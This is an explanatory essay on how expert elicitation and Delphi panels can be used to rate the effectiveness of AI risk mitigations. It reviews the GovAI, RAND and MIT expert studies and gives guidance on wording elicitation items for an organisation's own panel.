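# Using expert elicitation and Delphi methods to rate how well organisations' AI risk mitigations work

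## What expert elicitation is and why it is used for AI mitigations

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which risk mitigations to adopt. A mitigation is any action an organisation takes to make a harm from AI less likely or less severe, such as filtering a chatbot's answers or requiring a person to approve certain actions. Organisations cannot fund every proposed mitigation, and they usually have to choose before anyone has measured how well the proposals work. Expert elicitation can make that choice less arbitrary. It is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, together with their uncertainty, where data are lacking. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, adds that the judgments should be carefully reasoned and often take the form of probability distributions. He also warns against treating the procedure as a cheap alternative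 to doing the research.

### Why outcome evidence is scarce

The cleanest way to learn what a mitigation does would be a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides which firms adopt it and which do not. The trouble is the number of firms this takes. Suppose a harm strikes one firm in five each year and the mitigation would lower that to 12%. A standard formula for the size of each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

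where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly probabilities without and with the mitigation. The two constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 20% and 12% the result is about 325 firms in each group, all under observation for a year. If the harm strikes only one firm in a hundred, and the mitigation removes the same two-fifths of the risk, each group needs nearly 7,800 firms. The harms that worry people most are rarer still.

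A single firm with only its own incident log is worse off. If a mitigation cuts the yearly risk of an incident from 20% to 12%, the chance of three years without one rises from about 51% to about 68%, so three years without an incident are weak evidence that the mitigation works. Firms also tend to act just after a bad year, when a more ordinary year is likely to follow whatever they do. The 2022 book chapter *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* lists crediting the intervention with this return to normal among the common errors of judgment.

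AI systems change quickly, so a system tested in a trial may be out of use before the results arrive. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé attribute uncertainty about AI risks to the thin historical record, the speed of model development, and the fact that behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict behaviour after deployment. They give the example of cybersecurity, where people may know that an advanced system can help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks across an economy will become.

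The effects of individual mitigations are also hard to separate when a firm adopts several at once. After a scare, a firm will often tighten access rights, retrain its staff and hire outside testers within a few months. If incidents then fall, the record is not enough to tell how much each change contributed. Comparing firms is of limited help, because those that adopt many mitigations are probably more careful in other ways too.

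A firm can still count how many known attacks a filter stops, and experts should see that count before they answer. But it is uncertain how much stopping those attacks will reduce the harm the firm cares about once attackers adapt and real people start using the system.

Régis and her co-authors respond to the same scarcity differently. They describe a policy guide under which governments would put less weight on predicting probabilities and more on resilience, by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harms spread and keeping room to adapt. That seems right where nobody can offer even a rough range. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, treat such cases as "ignorance", which they separate from both chance variation and ordinary gaps in knowledge. Experts can help with the gaps, at least where they have partial knowledge, but they can't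 remove chance, and a number from a panel that knows nothing relevant is of little use. Still, a firm that can afford only one resilience measure has to guess which would help most. That choice will rest on somebody's estimate even if it goes unrecorded, and the case for elicitation is largely that it puts such estimates in writing.

### Four forms of elicitation

Procedures for doing this differ mainly in what the experts learn between their first answer and their last.

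- In a one-off survey, each expert answers once, alone, and the organisers combine the answers. It is cheap and can reach hundreds of people, but an expert who misread a question will probably never find out.
- The Delphi method is an anonymous survey repeated over rounds. Between rounds the experts see the group's answers and reasons, and they may revise their own.
- Some protocols add discussion. Experts typically answer privately, talk through their differences and then answer privately again. One example is the IDEA protocol, whose letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.
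- In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for stated events, and the organisers score them once the events have happened or failed to happen.

Only the forecasting tournament has a built-in check on accuracy, and that check works only once a question's outcome is known. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but nobody will be able to score that estimate for decades.

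Research has not shown which form of expert elicitation works best. Health care, where agencies often have to judge treatments on incomplete data, has probably studied the question more than most fields. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical evidence to support recommendations on almost any of the choices an organiser makes. It still defined a reference method, partly by working from principles, and an organiser of an AI panel is in much the same position.

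### The origin and design of Delphi

Delphi began at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four were economists, and the others were a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires, the highest answer was about 360 and the lowest was 167, a roughly twofold difference instead of a hundredfold one, though nobody knows whether the answers became more accurate.

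Sources differ slightly on the dates. Heise online dates the RAND report to November 1951, while *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) dates the introduction of repeated rounds with feedback to 1953. The work stayed secret for about a decade, until *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described it publicly and gave its aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts.

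*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes a typical exercise. The organisers ask experts for numbers, such as the probability of an event by a given date. They summarise the answers as a median and an interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers), return the summary to the experts and invite revisions. Anyone whose answer lies well outside the middle half has to justify it. The organisers circulate those justifications, then collect and circulate counter-arguments and ask for new estimates.

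Each part of the design answers a fault that Dalkey saw in committees:

- Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people. Dalkey cites studies in which the group's opinion followed whoever talked most, while success in influencing the group had no significant correlation with competence in the subject.
- Repetition keeps a hasty first answer from standing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, who ran a three-round Delphi with 272 experts, add that it lets people correct disagreements that come only from misread definitions.
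- Controlled feedback reduces what Dalkey calls noise, the irrelevant or redundant talk that fills a meeting and hides the useful material. The organisers decide what passes between the experts, usually in summary.
- A statistical group answer, usually the median, weakens the pressure to compromise, because nobody has to agree with anybody for the group to have an answer.

The median is also always at least as close to the true value as half of the individual answers, because answers on the other side of the median from the true value are at least as far away. This guarantee is weak, but it holds even if no one knows which experts are most accurate.

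Khodyakov (2023) describes the goal of Delphi as exploring whether a consensus exists, although people often assume the method produces agreement. Dalkey likewise considered a spread of opinion in the final round normal.

RAND tested the parts of the Delphi method on students, using almanac questions such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment that Dalkey reported in 1969, 23 people answered twenty questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. This feedback helped somewhat. The group median became more accurate on 8 questions, less accurate on 4 and stayed the same on 8. The participants then discussed the questions face to face in groups of two or three and answered once more. The discussion added almost nothing on balance, as the median improved on 9 questions and worsened on 8.

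In an earlier experiment, however, a control group answered the same questions twice without any feedback. Their answers converged about as much as the Delphi group's, and their second answers were as accurate. Some of Delphi's benefit, possibly a good deal of it, may come simply from asking people to think again.

RAND also published a critique of Delphi by one of its own researchers. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional method by the standards of social experiments, sampling and test design, and concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires and keep it at most as an informal aid to thinking. Dalkey himself conceded that systematic procedures lend results an air of objectivity that "may or may not be spurious". The early experiments do not really answer Sackman's criticism where AI mitigations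 are concerned, because they used almanac questions with known answers, which let the organisers check whether convergence brought accuracy. Where no such check exists, Dalkey wrote, one can report only that opinions converge.

### Forecasts, causal judgments and value judgments

How much that limitation matters depends on what the organisers ask. They can ask a panel for a forecast, a judgment of cause and effect, or a value judgment, and may ask for all three in one questionnaire.

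The question "Will this company report a leak of customer data before the end of next year?" calls for a forecast. Once that year ends, anyone can compare the stated probability with the outcome.

Experts who estimate how much human approval of the system's actions would lower the chance of a leak are making a judgment about cause and effect. They have to compare the company's year with the mitigation to the same year without it, and only one of those years will happen. Whether a leak occurs that year doesn't show whether the mitigation worked, because a year without a leak might have gone the same way without the mitigation, and a leak can happen even if the mitigation made it less likely. Checking the estimate directly would take something like the trial described above, so in practice most judgments of this sort go unchecked.

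Deciding whether a lower chance of a leak is worth the delay to customers requires a value judgment. Two people can agree on every fact about leaks and delays and still decide differently. Panels will readily make such judgments, but Dalkey noted in 1969 that, on the prevailing view, there is no clear sense in which value judgments are accurate.

A rating of effectiveness is a judgment about cause and effect, but experts can easily mix in their values. Suppose two experts rate the effectiveness of human approval from 1 to 5. Both expect the same reduction in leaks, but one gives it a 5 because privacy matters a great deal to her, and the other gives it a 2 because he thinks the delays are intolerable. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, which deals mainly with conservation, attributes this problem to vague wording, which lets experts shade their estimates towards caution or towards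 development. It recommends asking experts for quantities and probabilities rather than for advice on what to do.

How ratings change between rounds may hint at whether experts have mixed judgements of value with judgements of fact. Dalkey mentions some evidence that people expressing personal values hardly change their answers after seeing the group's. If ratings don't converge, the experts could therefore be disagreeing about values. They could equally be disagreeing about facts, and only their written reasons are likely to show which.

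Even purely factual answers vary in how much evidence supports them. Dalkey divided the information used in decisions into knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it, speculation, which has little or none, and opinion, which covers the broad middle ground. Experts asked about human approval in an ordinary office can draw on long experience of similar checks, so their answers count as opinion. Answers about mitigations for systems that do not yet exist are much closer to speculation, and Dalkey doubted how useful refined speculation is to a decision-maker.

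### Effectiveness, ease of implementation and cost

Effectiveness is one of the things an organisation needs to know when choosing among mitigations. A mitigation's effectiveness is how much it changes the probability or severity of a stated harm, compared with a stated alternative. The alternative is often business as usual, in which the organisation adopts no further mitigations. If a mitigation cuts the yearly risk of a harm from 20% to 12%, the relative risk reduction is 40%.

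Ease of implementation is how likely the organisation is to get the mitigation working, given its skills, technology, authority and incentives. Cost is the money, staff time, delay and lost usefulness the mitigation requires. Both are easier to check than effectiveness. A firm that adopts the mitigation will learn within months whether it is running, and can see at least the money it spent in its accounts. So a panel's accuracy on cost and ease does not show that it is right about effectiveness.

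A hypothetical firm runs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Each year, the firm faces a 20% chance of a customer-data leak that would cost it $5 million. It is considering (A) human approval of the agent's high-risk actions, (B) an outside test before deployment and (C) staff training.

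## What expert panels have said about AI mitigations

Four studies come closest to rating mitigations like the three that firm is considering, but their experts answered quite different questions. In 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked experts which safety practices the leading AI companies should adopt. In a 2024 survey, experts assessed how effective 27 mitigations would be against large-scale harms. RAND ran a Delphi on laws and policies in early 2025 and published it in March 2026. In a Delphi published in June 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to estimate the probabilities of catastrophe with and without mitigations.

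Some of the results look contradictory. Experts put outside audits near the top in two of these studies and near the bottom in another. Much of the contradiction seems to come from differences in the questions, so it helps to know exactly what each group was asked.

### Agreement with safety practices

The GovAI survey, published as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), was about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main examples of these "AGI labs" and also include Microsoft and Meta. They sent the one-off survey to 92 experts from the labs, academia and civil society, and 51 answered.

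The experts rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or said that they didn't know. The researchers took the mean rating for each statement, leaving out the "don't know" responses.

The experts liked nearly everything. The mean across all 50 statements was 1.39, and the average practice had the agreement of 85.2% of respondents. Out of 2,285 individual ratings, only 4.5% expressed disagreement, which is roughly a hundred. The highest means went to:

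- risk assessment before deployment (1.9)
- evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's potential for misuse (1.9)
- third-party audits of models before deployment (1.8)
- safety restrictions on deployed models, for example on who can use them (1.8)
- red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses (1.8)

98% of respondents agreed with each of these. The statements with the lowest mean agreement were that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, not deploy models much more capable than any existing one, and let researchers from rival labs scrutinise a model before deployment. More respondents agreed than disagreed with all three. The statement about not deploying much more capable models drew the most opposition in the survey, but only 16.2% of respondents disagreed with it.

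A list on which almost everything scores well is not much use to an organisation that has the resources for only five of fifty practices. The respondents could agree with as many practices as they liked and never had to choose between them.

The wording probably explains some of the agreement. One statement was that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions", and another that they should take "adequate measures" against espionage. Both are hard to oppose, since anyone who thinks a particular restriction goes too far can call it inappropriate and still agree with the statement. Several statements near the bottom would require a company to give something up, such as secrecy about a coming release. But vague wording can't explain all of the agreement, because the fairly specific demand to hire an external red team came fifth.

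Respondents from the labs agreed more strongly (mean 1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), although Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any single statement. As the experts closest to the technology, the lab respondents may have seen better what was needed. They may also have been approving of what their employers already did, since some of the statements came from the labs' existing or planned practices.

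The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators review the paper. In *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the reviewer's two main criticisms were that safety-minded people may have been over-represented and that it is hard to infer from agreement in the abstract what would happen in practice. Over 40% of the respondents had ties to AGI labs. Of the 33 who let GovAI publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. The reviewer also wondered whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a release.

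The evaluators also objected to the conclusions. Schuett and colleagues inferred from the answers that the labs needed to improve their risk management, and one evaluator could not see how this followed. That objection seems right, because a survey of what labs should do does not measure what they are doing. Still, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both evaluators rated the paper highly, though the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest.

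The word "should" is the more basic problem for rating effectiveness, because answers depend on a practice's cost and the respondent's values as well as its effect. Someone who thinks bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) prevent very little harm might still strongly agree that organisations should offer them, because they are cheap.

### Effectiveness against systemic risks

The 2024 survey came closer to what an organisation needs, because its respondents rated effectiveness against named harms. It covered systemic risk from general-purpose AI, meaning society-wide harm from models that can do many kinds of task. The researchers asked 76 experts to rate 27 mitigations against four such risks, including the disruption of critical sectors. Incident reporting, third-party audits before deployment and pre-deployment risk assessments ranked highest.

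GovAI's respondents had also put pre-deployment risk assessment first, third-party model audits third and incident reporting tenth. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, because one group was asked about effectiveness and the other about what companies should do. But the two lists of mitigations overlap a good deal. Both include registering large training runs in advance, checking customers' identities and releasing models in stages. The field is also small, so the two groups of experts may have shared members, and they had certainly read many of the same papers.

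The two sets of results differ on some measures. Bug bounties ranked 19th of 50 in GovAI's survey, but appear to have ranked near the bottom of the 27 mitigations when experts considered disruption of critical sectors. Registering large training runs seems to have ranked low in both.

The mitigations that did best in 2024 are hard to rate for effectiveness because they produce information, which prevents harm only when somebody acts on it. As an invented example, suppose auditors find 60% of the serious faults in a model. If the company fixes two-thirds of those, audits remove 40% of the faults, but if it fixes only one-third, they remove 20%. Two experts could agree about how good the auditors are and still give very different ratings, because only one of them trusts companies to act on what the auditors find.

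### Laws and policies that push companies to act

RAND's study addressed more or less this question of whether companies will act. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) examined which legal and policy measures would give developers reason to reduce the risk of catastrophic harms such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI for bioweapons, and loss of human control.

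Twenty-four US-based experts in AI technology and policy took part in the Delphi, which ran online in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, they evaluated 11 categories of measure. To judge each category, an expert has to consider at least two causal steps: whether the measure would change what developers do, and whether that change would lower the probability of the catastrophe. The expert also has to judge the measure's desirability and feasibility.

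The panel was not optimistic. It judged most of the categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility. Two categories stood out as the most promising:

- incentives to find and disclose risks
- voluntary safety standards

The experts considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors the least promising options. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

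Over the rounds, the panel became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. The experts may have read good reasons for doubt, or just moved towards the group's view. Some may also have been reacting to the news, because a new US administration took office in those same weeks. The direction of the change doesn't show which of these happened.

Each of the 24 experts makes up about 4% of the panel, so small differences between categories in the middle of the list shouldn't carry much weight. The contrast between the top and the bottom is harder to dismiss because it follows a clear pattern. The categories that RAND singles out as promising leave the decision with the developer, while those it singles out as unpromising involve compulsion. So the experts may have been judging compulsion in general, at that moment in American politics, as much as the merits of audits or standards.

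### Why audits did well with some experts and badly with others

An organisation that read only the top lines of these studies would come away confused about audits.

| Study | What the experts judged | Kind of audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 51 experts, 2023 | Whether AGI labs should do it | Third-party audit of a model, commissioned by the lab | 3rd of 50 |
| 2024 survey, 76 experts | Effectiveness against four systemic risks | Third-party audit of a model before deployment | Among the top three of 27 |
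| Romanosky and colleagues, 24 experts, 2025 | Promise of a legal or policy category, including desirability and feasibility | Mandatory audits | Among the least promising of 11 |

The most important difference is probably between effectiveness and feasibility. In an invented example, an audit law would cut the yearly probability of a harm by 40% if it passed and the government enforced it, but there is only a 10% chance of that. A voluntary standard would cut the probability by 10%, and there is an 80% chance that companies adopt it. The expected reduction is therefore 4% for the audit law and 8% for the standard. An expert who believed these numbers would rank the audit law far ahead on effectiveness but behind on overall promise, and the two rankings would be consistent.

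Requiring audits by law may also make them more or less effective. A company that pays for an audit voluntarily probably wants to know the result, while one that is forced to have an audit may look for the most lenient auditor. But a law would also reach the companies that most need an audit, which are the least likely to ask for one. Experts can reasonably disagree about which effect is bigger.

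The same GovAI respondents rated several related practices differently. Third-party audits of *models* ranked third, but third-party audits of a lab's *governance structures* ranked 31st and an internal audit team ranked 36th, so "audits" is too broad a category to rate. Respondents also gave lower ratings to several practices that involve the government. Registering large training runs with a state actor ranked 43rd, and notifying a state actor before deployment ranked 46th. But reporting safety incidents to state actors and other labs ranked 10th, so these experts did not object to all state involvement.

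The experts differed as well. GovAI drew heavily on people from the AI labs, while RAND's panel was made up of US-based technology and policy experts, who may know more about what a legislature would pass. The dates could matter too, since the political climate may have changed in the almost two years between the GovAI survey and the RAND panel. There are only three studies, and they all differ in question, people and date, so nobody can work out how much each difference contributed. Asking one panel to rate voluntary and mandatory audits separately, on effectiveness and then on feasibility, would do more to explain the differences in results than comparing the old studies further.

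Some form of disclosure has done well most consistently, whether experts were asked about what labs should do, about effectiveness or about policy. They ranked incident reporting tenth of 50 in 2023 and among the top three in 2024, and the RAND panel favoured incentives to find and disclose risks. However, these incentives are a different measure from incident reporting, and bug bounties ranked low in 2024, which is a reason for caution.

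### Feasibility judgments and later events

RAND's panel judged feasibility in early 2025, and some of the relevant events have since happened.

The record of the panel's predictions is mixed so far. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* (June 2026) describes a Trump administration executive order on voluntary government access to advanced AI models before release. The order followed alarm over the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. TechTarget counts this federal order among the most significant AI governance actions to date, but it falls well short of the comprehensive measures that the panel thought unlikely. It also fits the panel's view that voluntary arrangements had better prospects than compulsory ones. The period the panel considered runs to at least 2030.

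Illinois's audit law of July 2026 supports Romanosky and colleagues' expectation that progress might come from the states. But mandatory audits were among the panel's least promising categories. The law counts at least slightly against that judgment if "feasible" meant feasible anywhere in the United States, but not if it meant feasible in Congress.

This is a good reason to ask about feasibility as a forecast, with a named actor and a date. For example, in one wave of its recurring expert panel, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with strong track records when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The organisers will eventually be able to score those answers, but almost no outcome could show that a rating of "uncertain feasibility" was wrong.

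Researchers also disagree about how far voluntary measures can go. RAND's researchers suggest that decision-makers concentrate on the more promising categories that don't need the federal government. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs rules with enforcement. In its account, a developer who slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

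These positions are more compatible than they sound, because one is about what could happen soon in the United States and the other is about what would be sufficient. RAND acknowledges in its summary that even the most promising approaches have limitations. The MIT panel rated how responsible different actors are for addressing each risk, and typically gave both general-purpose AI developers and governance actors, such as regulators and standards bodies, a 4 or 5 out of 5. It never voted on voluntary versus mandatory measures. The authors inferred the need for enforcement from the ratings, and they may well be right, but that inference shouldn't count as a finding of the panel.

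### Catastrophic risk with and without mitigations

The MIT panel estimated the size of the risks in two scenarios. Its study is the only one of the four that yields something like a number for the effect of mitigations. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025, with 214 experts completing all three. For the severity estimates, each expert rated only the risks within their own area of knowledge, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

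According to MIT FutureTech, experts took one risk at a time and divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. Where a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to base their rating on the most severe. They did this once for business as usual and once for a scenario of "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

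The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The size of the drop from 18 to five depends on the threshold, since a risk that falls from 10.5% to 9.5% leaves the list despite barely changing. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a convenient reference level with no special status.

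The drops in the individual probabilities are more informative. For dangerous capabilities, the probability fell from 21.5% to 12%, which is a drop of 9.5 percentage points, or a relative risk reduction of about 44% (9.5 / 21.5).

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall (points) | Relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
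| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | 8 | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or cyber-offence that could cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that developers or states release unsafe systems because they are racing each other. The experts expected mitigations to reduce both risks by about the same number of percentage points, but this would remove about 58% of the risk from racing and less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities. The 58% could be anywhere from about 55% to 61% because the published figures with mitigations are rounded.

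Whether to use percentage points or relative reductions depends on the question. Percentage points show how much catastrophe a set of mitigations would avert. Relative reductions are usually better for judging how well the mitigations work on a given risk, or for applying the estimate to a setting where the starting risk is different. Saeri and colleagues note that risks with a higher starting probability have more room to fall, and that their design can't separate this from a belief that some risks are easier to mitigate. Relative reductions remove some of the effect of starting probability.

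Comparing averages can still mislead. In an invented panel of two, one expert thinks mitigations would lower a risk from 40% to 20%, and the other thinks the risk is 2% with or without them. The average falls from 21% to 11%, a relative reduction of 48%. The experts' individual relative reductions are 50% and zero, which average 25%. The first calculation gives more weight to experts who think the risk is high, because their estimates have further to fall. The relative reductions in the table have the same weakness, so anyone relying on them should calculate each expert's reduction from the study's public data.

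The differences were statistically significant for all 24 risks, meaning that experts consistently gave lower numbers for the second scenario. This is unsurprising, because that scenario describes cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The test is not evidence about whether such efforts would work.

The experts' written reasons were more pessimistic than their numerical estimates, at least for misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against human goals. Between rounds, the panel saw an AI-generated summary of 12 comments on misalignment. Several of the commenters doubted that pragmatic approaches would be enough, and one expected them to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". Yet the panel's average probability of catastrophe from misalignment fell by nearly half, from 17% to 9%. Perhaps the experts who wrote comments were more sceptical than those who didn't, or perhaps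 a fall of that size seems smaller to someone filling in a long questionnaire than it does on paper.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though the authors state that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. Many of the panellists are also co-authors. Co-authorship is an understandable reward for three rounds of work, but it leaves fewer independent experts to criticise the result. The authors also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters.

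The most important limitation here is that we don't know which mitigations the experts had in mind. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages of policies. One may have been thinking of tighter security at the labs and another of an international treaty. The 44% is therefore the expected effect of an unspecified set of mitigations, and it can't be divided among audits, filters and incident reports.

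Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which mitigations will work, which ones organisations should implement, or how tractable each risk is. They also left out costs and side effects. They suggest that a dedicated Delphi study could assess the effectiveness and tractability of mitigations to help weigh costs against benefits. No such study appears to have been published by early October 2026.

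### What this leaves for an ordinary firm

These panels are only loosely relevant to the hypothetical firm with the AI agent. Its outside test before deployment (B) has the best support, since it resembles the third-party audits and red teaming that experts endorsed in 2023 and the audits they rated effective in 2024. But those experts were thinking of companies that build powerful general-purpose models. A firm that has bought an agent and connected it to its own customer records has different faults to look for, such as overly broad access rights, and much less power to fix the model if testers find a fault in it.

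The closest item on GovAI's list to human approval of the agent's high-risk actions (A) is dual control, which ranked 23rd of 50. Dual control means that critical decisions by a lab's own staff, such as releasing a model, should need at least two people. Approving dozens of an agent's actions a day is a different job, and people may well start clicking "yes" without looking. None of the 50 statements was about staff training (C), so the firm can't infer anything from its absence from the top of the list.

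The MIT figures don't transfer either, though they are tempting to use because they are percentages. On that study's scale, a loss of $5 million counts as "substantial", two levels below catastrophic, while a catastrophic financial loss starts at $100 billion. A mitigation that nearly halves the chance of a catastrophe might do almost nothing to prevent a leak of customer records, and the reverse is just as possible.

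## Defining the mitigation and the comparison

A firm that wants figures for its own agent has to put its own questions to a panel of experts. Finding mitigations to ask about is easy because the published lists are very long, but turning an entry such as "human oversight" into a question that every expert interprets the same way is much harder.

### The catalogue

One of the longest lists is the AI Risk Mitigation Repository, which researchers at MIT released in 2026. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, it holds 2,206 mitigations from 47 frameworks. The team screened more than 12,000 records from literature databases and asked 104 experts to suggest further documents, which added 90. It kept documents with a structured list of mitigations for use across sectors, and excluded those about a single risk or a single type of AI system. Excluding documents about a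 single type of system seems to rule out lists written only for AI agents, which is a drawback for the hypothetical firm.

The team sorted the entries by what each mitigation aims to achieve and how it brings about change, then revised these categories after feedback from 45 experts. The team also coded each mitigation by who carries it out, at what stage of an AI system's life it applies, which risk it addresses, and which part of risk management it supports. A language model helped with the coding, and the team checked its output against human reviewers' coding.

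The repository records mitigations that people have proposed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the repository doesn't show which ones organisations use or how effective they are, so a mitigation's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

An idea can appear many times in the catalogue, and so look popular, because one agency wrote a long document. For the first version of the catalogue, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents. Two of those documents, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the entries, or 45%.

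The 2025 scan also found that common terms cover quite different actions. "Red teaming" can involve many methods and many imagined attackers, and there is little agreement on who should do it. "Risk management" was even broader, covering actions that an expert can't sensibly give the same score. An earlier write-up of the scan, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), lists entries under that heading as varied as a formal method for analysing hazards and a change to the checks a company makes before buying an AI system.

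Companies' own descriptions don't fill the gap. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one mitigation, but that they rarely linked it to a specific risk. Without that link, an outsider can't tell what the mitigation involves or whether it is adequate. The team behind the repository proposes a reporting standard called PRIMER, meant to get organisations to describe mitigations consistently. If companies adopt it, panel organisers will have better descriptions to work from, but they will still have to check that each one includes everything an expert needs to rate the mitigation.

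### What an item has to settle

An item is the text an expert reads before rating one mitigation. It should specify six things, because experts will fill any gap with their own assumptions.

- Who carries out the mitigation. If the item mentions only "testing", one expert may picture the firm's own engineers and another an outside company with no stake in the launch date.
- Which system it applies to. Approval of actions means little for a chatbot that only answers questions, and a great deal for an agent that can send files.
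- Which harm it should reduce. Staff training may prevent careless leaks and do nothing about a determined attacker, so an expert who rates it against "security incidents" has to guess the mixture.
- Over what period. Reviewers may be alert in the first month and bored by the tenth. An expert also needs to know whether the clock starts when the firm decides on the mitigation or when the mitigation is working.
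- How thoroughly the organisation does it. An outside test could mean two days with a standard checklist or six weeks with full access to the system.
- What the alternative is. Without one, an expert may compare the mitigation with no protection at all, with current practice, or with whatever else the money could buy.

Experts can interpret an item differently when it doesn't specify the harm, as happened in the MIT Delphi on AI risks. One of its 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale had no entry for harm to an AI. Saeri and colleagues instructed experts to adapt the column on human rights instead. In their comments, experts said they found this difficult, and they disagreed about whether they were assigning responsibility for harm to AI systems or harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main figures and cautioned readers not to take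 its low ratings as a judgment that it was unimportant.

The item especially needs to specify how thoroughly the mitigation is carried out, because a mitigation done well can have a very different effect from the same mitigation as organisations usually do it. Someone who has designed approval systems may know how many bad actions an attentive reviewer would catch, but may not know what a busy support team will do in practice. If the item doesn't specify which is meant, optimistic experts will probably rate the mitigation as designed, while cynical experts will rate it as usually done.

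A firm deciding which mitigations to buy mostly needs the estimate for usual practice. The estimate for good practice is also useful, because a wide gap between the two suggests spending money on better implementation. The organisers need to avoid counting poor performance twice. If the effectiveness rating already allows for inattentive reviewers, experts shouldn't lower the ease-of-implementation rating for the same reason.

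### Choosing the comparison

The MIT Delphi described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, so experts could imagine different policies. Saeri and colleagues accepted the resulting noise because they feared that a more specific description, such as spending a set percentage of GDP, would anchor the experts' answers to a number. They doubted that even specialists would know what such a percentage meant in practice.

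Their reason is a good argument against using a percentage of GDP but a weaker one against naming actions. If the definition said that developers commission outside tests and governments require incident reports, experts would have no number to anchor on, though the wording could still steer them towards those two policies. A list of actions covering all 24 risks would have been long, and some actions would have been irrelevant to most of the risks. The short wording was defensible for a study meant to rank risks.

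Letting experts imagine the policies for themselves would be a bad choice in a study meant to rate mitigations, because those policies are what the experts would be rating. The resulting variation may also be worse than noise. If the imagined policies varied around a known package, the variation would partly cancel in the average, but here nobody knows what the average package was.

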